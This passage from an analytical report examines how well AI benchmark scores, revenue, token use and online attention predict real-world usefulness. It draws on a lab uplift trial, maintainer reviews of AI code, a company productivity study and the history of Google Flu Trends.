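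Written tests had pointed to a much larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and coding problems in biology. Those with AI models from the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). If AI had improved laboratory success by the same ratio, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% without AI to about 27% with it.

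Coincidentally, 27% was also the median forecast with AI, compared with 12% without it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey behind these forecasts, which questioned 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology before the results came in. The superforecasters were closest, at 8% without AI and 16% with it, and the virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%.

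If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people in that group would have finished instead of four, so the trial is strong evidence against that forecast. It is much weaker evidence about the relative benefit. The forecasters expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters' clearest error was overestimating how many novices would finish, with or without AI.

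Some of the benefit was already lost in the written tests, where models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

In both the programming and biology results, AI helped most on tasks that resembled a benchmark. The models were from mid-2025, however, and newer ones may help novices more. The forecasters don't expect a large change soon. After seeing the results, they predicted a 7% success rate with AI if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

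### What maintainers reject

METR had maintainers review code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The review examined only the step from passing the tests to producing code that a project would accept, and did not compare people working with and without AI. This narrow focus makes it easier to see where usefulness is lost.

Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, respectively. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than the Claude models' code. A forecaster with only the test scores would have missed this difference.

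The same problem appears across successive Claude models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, while the share that maintainers would merge stayed almost the same. Many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality, for example by ignoring the project's style. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in quality, and only three more changes passed the tests.

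The result was similar when METR used a lower standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

The tasks are also small. The human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the review can't show whether larger tasks would have similar results. METR suspects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. If so, part of the gap reflects how people use the models, and the gap could shrink without any change in benchmark scores.

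### One company's target

Observational studies can follow many more people for longer, but people choose when to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) they merged each month. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

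Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Using this method, called difference-in-differences, they estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

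That estimate is fairly sensitive to the method. A simpler method that averages over all the months after a developer started gives an increase of about 22%. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't started yet, give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as a calendar effect.

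The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, which people may do once it becomes a target. Developers did work slightly more days, but this accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits with METR's first trial, in which the projects averaged about ten years old.

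For someone forecasting from scores, the most important question is whether output jumped when better models appeared. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study by He and colleagues, who couldn't separate the effects of these releases from the steep rise in developers' use of AI. As a check, they tested for the effect of a made-up release in August 2025, when no model came out, and it appeared to be as large as the effects of the real ones. Even the unusually detailed records of the company they studied don't show how much extra output the better models brought.

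### From code to software that people use

Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with records of their AI use. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and compared what happened after adoption.

Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

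A forecast that AI will "raise software output" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the measure. Total usage may also understate value, since people have limited time for apps and might be spending the same hours on better ones.

The benefit can shrink at every step from a task to a product. A change that passes its tests may need more work before anyone merges it. Writing code faster saves little time for a developer who spends most of the day on design or meetings. Extra changes then have to wait for review, and a finished product may have no users.

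Demirer and colleagues describe this with an *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low. A standard formula with that elasticity shows what it means:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work AI helps with, H is the work that still depends on people, and both start at 1. The exponent, −3, comes from 1 − 1/0.25. The equal weights are only for illustration.

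If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A became infinitely large, output would rise by only 26% in total, because the human work limits it. But if A rises by 180% and H rises by 50%, output rises by 80%.

This would explain why a large rise in coding scores might have little effect on releases at first and a large effect later. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the company dealt with this mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Fixes and reversals after merging did not become noticeably more common, though these are coarse measures of quality.

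### Revenue, token use and adoption

Revenue and total usage cover a much larger part of the economy than any trial, but it is harder to tell what drives them. During 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, or roughly 2.2 doublings, while the top score on Epoch's capability index rose by about 11 points, from 142.7 to 154. That is about one doubling of revenue for every five points on the index, though this may not hold as a general rule.

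That rule is based on two dates. Any quantity that rose steadily during 2025 would give a similar rule. Elapsed time would too, with a doubling every 5.3 months.

The two rules give different forecasts only when the index speeds up or slows down. Between January and early September 2026, the top score rose by 13 points, to 167. The index rule implies that revenue grew sixfold over those eight months, and the calendar rule implies a little less than threefold. Periods like this can show whether the index improves a revenue forecast based on the date alone, but each one is only a single observation.

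Revenue can also affect scores. Companies spend part of their revenue on computing power to train the next model, so revenue and scores could rise together even if customers ignored what the models can do.

Token use measures how much text people send to and receive from models, counted in short pieces called tokens. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Between January and April 2025, use grew about fivefold, from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day. Revenue rose only from about $85,000 to just over $200,000 a day. Fradkin calculated revenue at April prices throughout, so price cuts can't explain the difference. The slower revenue growth probably reflects a shift towards cheaper models.

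Using more tokens does not necessarily mean getting more work done, either. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, including the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. A model that reasons for longer therefore appears more heavily used, even if it handles the same number of requests. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

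Adoption figures show how many users a tool has, not how much they use it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for signs of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects, such as commits that name an agent as co-author. It estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects had adopted one by 21 February 2026. An earlier version of the paper said adoption was growing in line with the tools' capability, and cited METR's time horizons as evidence.

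Coding agents only appeared in 2024, however, so their adoption began near zero and would have risen alongside almost any measure of AI progress. Adoption also can't exceed 100% of projects, so its growth must eventually slow even if time horizons keep doubling.

Like benchmarks, adoption surveys can have breaks. The US Census Bureau changed the AI question in its business survey, so forecasters can't treat the answers from before and after the change as one series.

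### What two rising lines can't show

Two straight lines that both rise over time have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they measure. Real data are noisier, but the correlation between a capability index and revenue over three or four years still mostly reflects that both went up. More frequent data don't solve this, because 36 monthly points along two smooth trends contain little information beyond the trends' slopes.

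Comparing changes in scores with changes in revenue is a better test. If scores predict revenue, unusually fast rises in scores should come before unusually fast revenue growth. But with only a few years of data and an unknown delay between the two, a forecaster could easily find a delay that fits by chance.

Comparing different models at the same time removes the shared trend. Fradkin's data from spring 2025 include one such comparison:

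| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| Price per million tokens | $3.00 | $1.25 |
| Use on OpenRouter | Higher | Lower |

Developers made more use of the lower-scoring, higher-priced model. Fradkin suggests that it may have had qualities the benchmark didn't measure, or that branding and better integration with coding tools kept people using it. But Gemini had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended, and its first version on OpenRouter was free, with usage limits. OpenRouter also doesn't record use of ChatGPT or other companies' own apps. The highest score doesn't guarantee the most use, but we can't conclude much more from one pair of models.

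Researchers could also compare companies that switched to a better model at different times. The records He and colleagues used didn't show which model each developer was using. They doubt that this information would have been enough, because developers switch models gradually and tend to use AI more as they do.

A third option is to compare occupations. If AI scores improve faster on accounting tasks than on legal ones, AI should change accountants' work sooner than lawyers'. This comparison would hold the date fixed, but it requires scores that differ between occupations. Models that do well on most benchmarks also tend to do well on those meant to resemble paid work, so there may be little variation to study.

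The most direct test would randomly give people either an older or a newer model. Dividing the difference between the two groups' output by the difference between the models' scores would estimate how much more useful each extra point makes a model, at least for that kind of work.

### Overstatement or delay

The gap between scores and outcomes has two main explanations. One is that scores overstate usefulness, because benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. The other is that usefulness lags while people learn to use the models and companies reorganise their work.

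The maintainers' review is the best evidence that scores overstate usefulness, because it covered the same changes that had passed the tests. Learning to use AI better wouldn't make those changes acceptable. The laboratory trial also gives little evidence that practice soon closes the gap between scores and usefulness. Participants who used AI more did no better on the cell culture task, and between the second and eighth weeks the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them.

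The company study fits better with a delay. Three months after developers started using AI, their output was about 1.5 times its earlier level, and after nine months it was almost twice the earlier level. But the models also improved during those months, so experience may not explain all of the increase.

Revenue complicates both explanations. It grew faster in 2025 than most forecasters had expected, so customers were paying for AI well before trials had found a clear benefit for experienced programmers. They may have been paying for uses the trials didn't cover, or in the hope of later gains.

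Benchmark scores are hard to forecast from because neither the amount by which they overstate useful work nor the delay before gains appear seems to be stable. GPT-5 lost more of its score to poor code quality than the Claude models did, and the company's gains built up over at least nine months of use instead of arriving after a fixed delay. If maintainers always merged half of the changes that passed the tests, a forecaster could halve the score, and a delay of known length would let them use last year's scores to predict this year's output.

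Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people the same model for a long time and measuring their output repeatedly. If usefulness is merely delayed, output should keep rising even though the model's score doesn't change. But AI developers now replace their models every few months, so the people in such a study would soon be working with an outdated one. The METR follow-up suggests that many would refuse to do that.

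## Online discussion, searches and other measures of attention

Many people post about AI, search for it and bookmark AI software, and anyone can count much of this activity for free. A forecaster might use these counts to predict how much attention AI will get, how widely people will adopt it, or what AI systems will be able to do.

The AI studies below mostly test whether one measure of attention predicts another taken soon afterwards. Some of their measures, such as the number of people who contribute to a project, are closer to measures of adoption. None tests whether Google searches, counts of research papers, or posts on Hacker News, Reddit or X predict later AI capability. The best-documented test of an attention signal is Google's attempt to track influenza through searches.

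### Stars after a Hacker News post

Hacker News is a forum where programmers and start-up founders share links and vote on them. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,195 posts from May 2022 to May 2024 that had a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM" in the title and linked to one of 1,814 GitHub projects. Projects gained more stars, forks (copies of the code made by other users) and contributors in the month after the post than in the month before.

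That comparison covers only 163 projects, because the researchers left out any that were less than six months old when posted. Most projects appeared on Hacker News within a week of their creation, so these 163 are unusual. Someone who posts an older project may be announcing a new version, which would attract users even without the post. The researchers call the month before the post their control group, but it consists of the same projects. Similar projects that nobody posted would be a better comparison group.

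In *Launch-Day Diffusion*, Kraishan (2025) tracked the stars of 138 AI projects that people posted in 2024 and 2025. The projects gained an average of 121 stars in the first 24 hours after the post and 289 in the first week. Most gained fewer, because a few very popular projects raised the average. Star counts had been flat before the post, so the post probably caused much of the rise. However, this study also has no comparison group, and Kraishan says it can't establish causation.

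If the post did cause the rise, the new stars are mainly evidence that many people saw the project, and only weak evidence that the software is good. Projects posted between 12:00 and 18:00 UTC gained about 200 more stars than those posted at the worst times of day. That figure isn't adjusted for differences between the projects, but if even half of it is due to timing, two equally good projects could end up about 100 stars apart. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues also found that at least 19% of posters were promoting their own project, which gives them a reason to seek attention.

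Kraishan also tried to predict how many stars a project would get in its first week, using information available before launch. The best model had an R² of 0.48 on 28 projects that weren't used to fit it. But its most important input was the post's score on Hacker News, which depends on votes cast after the launch, so a forecaster wouldn't have it in time. The paper also gives conflicting results for its simpler linear model, whose R² at 48 hours is negative in the text and 0.61 in a table.

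What people write might be more informative than how much they write. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments and found that projects with positive comments averaged more commits and pull requests over the next five months. They didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance, and an active project may attract both praise and further work.

In their data, the number of AI posts rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and posts with "ChatGPT" in the title spiked again after the launch of GPT-4. Someone counting posts would have seen each surge only after the release. Over the following year the number of posts held steady while the projects' monthly gains in stars and forks shrank, so two measures of attention to the same kind of software can show different trends.

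### Topics that were visible early

Konstantine Buhler, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, and an intern, Oliver Cho, ranked the most-discussed topics on Hacker News for every year since 2007, according to State of AI's *Sequoia Spent the Summer Measuring 20 Years of Hype* (2026). Language models entered the top 15 in 2016 and reached first place in 2022. AI coding entered at number 12 in 2021 and leads in 2026. Cryptocurrency appeared in 2011, six years before its first peak. Buhler concludes that online communities often know where technology is heading well before the rest of the market. He isn't a disinterested judge, because his job as an investor is to spot such trends early.

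The ranking compares discussion with later discussion, so it can show that people talked about language models in 2016 and more in 2022, but not what the models could do in either year. The term "large language model" was rare in 2016, so its entry for language models probably depends on someone deciding later which posts were about them.

A bigger problem is that nobody has reported how many topics appeared low on the list and went nowhere. Suppose 100 topics appear there over the years and five of them later lead. Then:

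share of leading topics that appeared early = 5 / 5 = 100%

share of early topics that later led = 5 / 100 = 5%

Every winner was visible early, but only 5% of the topics that appeared went on to win. Buhler's examples are all winners, so they don't show how often an early appearance leads to success. Winners also almost inevitably appear early, because a topic that climbs gradually has to pass through the lower ranks first. State of AI raises a similar objection, that the chart includes only topics that lasted long enough to be worth plotting.

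Even a 5% success rate might be useful. If there were 1,000 possible topics and only those five ever led, a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time, so a choice from the list would be right ten times as often. Working out the real figure would require the full ranking for every year, including the failures.

Buhler listed the most valuable company founded each year under that year's topics. For 2021, the company was Anthropic and the leading topic was cryptocurrency. He takes mismatches like this as evidence that chasing hype rarely leads to lasting success. But language models had entered the top 15 five years earlier, so the same chart could equally support the claim that discussion on Hacker News predicted the rise of Anthropic's field. Another company founded in 2021 may also become more valuable than Anthropic.

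Attention can be very persistent, so predicting that next year's list will match this year's may be a hard baseline to beat. Topics related to Elon Musk's companies have been in the top 15 for fourteen years in a row.

### Grading old comments

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, came closer to comparing discussion with later events. He gave a language model each of the 30 front-page articles from every day of December 2015, 930 in all, along with its comments. The model summarised what had happened since and graded individual commenters on how well they had foreseen it. This cost about $58.

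This is an inexpensive way to find interesting old predictions, but it doesn't test whether discussion predicts AI capability. The threads' topics range from programming languages to a SpaceX launch, and there is no baseline. The model also has information about the outcome when it grades a comment, so it may count a vague remark as a correct prediction. The top-ranked commenter in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* averages 3.83 over 25 grades, but some of the A+ grades seem to reflect sound analysis of the software of the time as much as forecasting.

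With so many commenters, a few would also get high grades by luck. Karpathy could check for this by grading the same people's comments from another month. If the best commenters of December 2015 did no better than average in December 2016, their high grades would be useless for deciding whom to believe.

### How Google Flu Trends worked

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this share after a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimate was ready about a day after each week ended. It was a *nowcast*, an estimate of something that has already happened but nobody has reported yet. Nowcasting should be much easier than predicting what AI models will do next year.

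Google built the original model in four steps:

1. Count how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week, from 2003 to 2007.
2. Compare the history of each search with the CDC's figures for the same weeks.
3. Keep the 45 searches that matched best, and add them together.
4. Fit a line from the combined search share to the share of doctor visits.

According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, the model used log-odds for both quantities. If Q is the share of searches that are among the 45 and V is the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, then

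log(V / (1 − V)) = β₀ + β₁ · log(Q / (1 − Q))

Google estimated β₀ and β₁ from past data. Using the line later assumes that people with the same level of illness will keep searching in the same way.

Choosing 45 searches from 50 million to match only 1,152 official data points also makes chance matches likely. If one unrelated search in a million fitted those points well, there would be 50 of them, more than Google kept. The developers found some, including searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season, and removed them by hand. But searches that sound related to flu and actually track winter are harder to spot.

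### Where it failed

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared ten years of Google's estimates with official figures. The original model fitted its own data well, but its fit was much worse in later use:

| Area | R² in the fitting period, 2003–2007 | R² afterwards, to August 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
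| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The later period includes the first wave of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, which the model almost completely missed. The wave came outside the usual flu season, and the data Google used to choose the searches included no such outbreak. That September, Google introduced a new model fitted to data that included the first 20 weeks of the pandemic.

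The new model did better in autumn 2009 but greatly overestimated the 2012–13 flu season. The excess in the table below is the percentage of visits above the normal seasonal level, summed over the weeks of each epidemic.

| US epidemic | Official excess | Google's excess at the time | Google ÷ official | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009 | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
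| Winter 2012–13 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.7 | 0.90 |

R², the squared correlation, was high every time, so the two lines rose and fell together. But multiplying every estimate by three would leave the correlation unchanged. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) calculated both correlations and root mean squared errors between Google's estimates and the CDC's data. Olson and colleagues report that Cook, Conrad and colleagues judged the original model to have performed well before and during the pandemic, and object that this judgement relied on correlations.

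Google's estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the 2011–12 season, it exceeded the official level by more than 50%.

Alarming news reports in the winter of 2012–13 are a common explanation for the overestimates, and they may have contributed by leading healthy people to search for flu. But the estimates had already been too high for more than a year, and the 2009 model had still worked during the scares over bird flu and swine flu.

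Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if flu cases didn't increase. Searches about treating flu, and about telling it apart from a cold, correlated closely with the errors in Google's flu estimates. This is consistent with the changes contributing to the errors but doesn't prove that they did, because Google never published the 45 searches it used for the estimates.

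### Official data as a rival and a partner

In an out-of-sample comparison, estimates of current flu levels based only on older CDC figures and the time of year were off by an average of 0.311 percentage points. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.486, a skill of −0.56 relative to the CDC-based estimates. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave better estimates than Google did.

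Combining the two sources reduced the average error to 0.232, a skill of 0.25 over the baseline. When Google's estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next. The combined model used Google's recent errors as an input, so it could correct for this.

The CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive, so it matters here too which version of the data a study uses. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that most earlier studies ignored these revisions and made Google Flu Trends seem less accurate than it was. They used an archive of first-release figures for the whole country and ten regions. For each week, they predicted the official flu level from the last three weeks of CDC data and the last four weeks of Google data, using a model trained on the data available by then. The table compares the model's mean squared error with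 that of a standard forecast from CDC data alone.

| Season | CDC data alone | Google alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 |
| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 |

Google alone beat the official data in only one season, but the combination beat it in four out of five. The combination's skill over the forecast from CDC data is about 0.10 across all five seasons and about 0.29 when 2012–13 is left out.

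In the 2012–13 season, when Google's error was largest, this method removed 89% of that error (the abstract gives 80%). Kandula and Shaman present this as evidence that the method could have prevented Google's worst failure, but the remaining error was 43% larger than that of the forecast from CDC data alone.

Their season-by-season errors show that the CDC's first figure for a week was closer to the final one than the combined estimate was in four of the five seasons. They nevertheless describe the combined estimate as more accurate. The CDC's first figure came out about a week after the combined estimate, so the advantage of searches was their speed.

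*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also supports using both sources. Its model constantly updates the relation between searches and illness. Adding Google's data to past flu levels reduced the model's out-of-sample error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history it used. An attention signal can therefore be useful even when it is a poor substitute for the official measurement, if someone keeps checking it against that measurement.

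All these tests concern the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, point out that flu-like illness doesn't necessarily rise and fall with influenza infections, since other viruses cause similar symptoms. Flu Trends could therefore estimate those visits accurately and still misjudge the level of influenza.

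### Whose attention the signals measure

A relation between attention and an outcome may hold in one population but not in another. The updated flu model put the autumn 2009 peak in New York City three weeks too early, although its national estimates fitted well. Kandula and Shaman found much larger errors in individual states than in the regions around them, especially in states with fewer people. One possible reason is that Google may have treated rare searches as zero, which would leave less information about small states.

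For AI, the differences between populations are probably larger. Hacker News is an English-language forum with many programmers, so its users may discuss a new coding tool early and overlook one that accountants or nurses use. State of AI notes that whole industries with large revenues hardly appear there. Search terms can narrow the population further. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues found AI posts using a list of terms that includes Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral but no Chinese models, so their search would miss a post whose title mentioned only Qwen or DeepSeek.

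The people who produce a signal also change over time. When a product is new, a search for its name may come from someone who wants to try it. Later, regular users open the app directly, and more of the searches may come from people reading about it in the news. Search volume could then fall while adoption rises.

Google Trends can change its values for past dates when a new download includes a higher peak. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* describes a scale from 0 to 100, on which the highest point in the chosen period is always 100. Suppose a term accounts for two in every million searches in 2024 and four in 2025. Google Trends shows 50 and 100. If the share reaches eight in 2026, a new download covering all three years shows 25, 50 and 100. The values for 2024 and 2025 have halved although the term's share of searches in those years has not changed,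 so a backtest needs either the original download or a way to put both downloads on the same scale.

The flu studies suggest a way to test whether attention predicts AI capability. A researcher could forecast the top ECI score from past scores, then add the number of posts or searches available when each forecast is made and check whether this reduces the error for later models. The flu forecasters could correct their search data with a new official figure every week. But Epoch's trend line for the recent pace of AI progress is based on only 13 record-setting models, so a researcher would have far fewer chances to notice a change in the relation between attention and capability.
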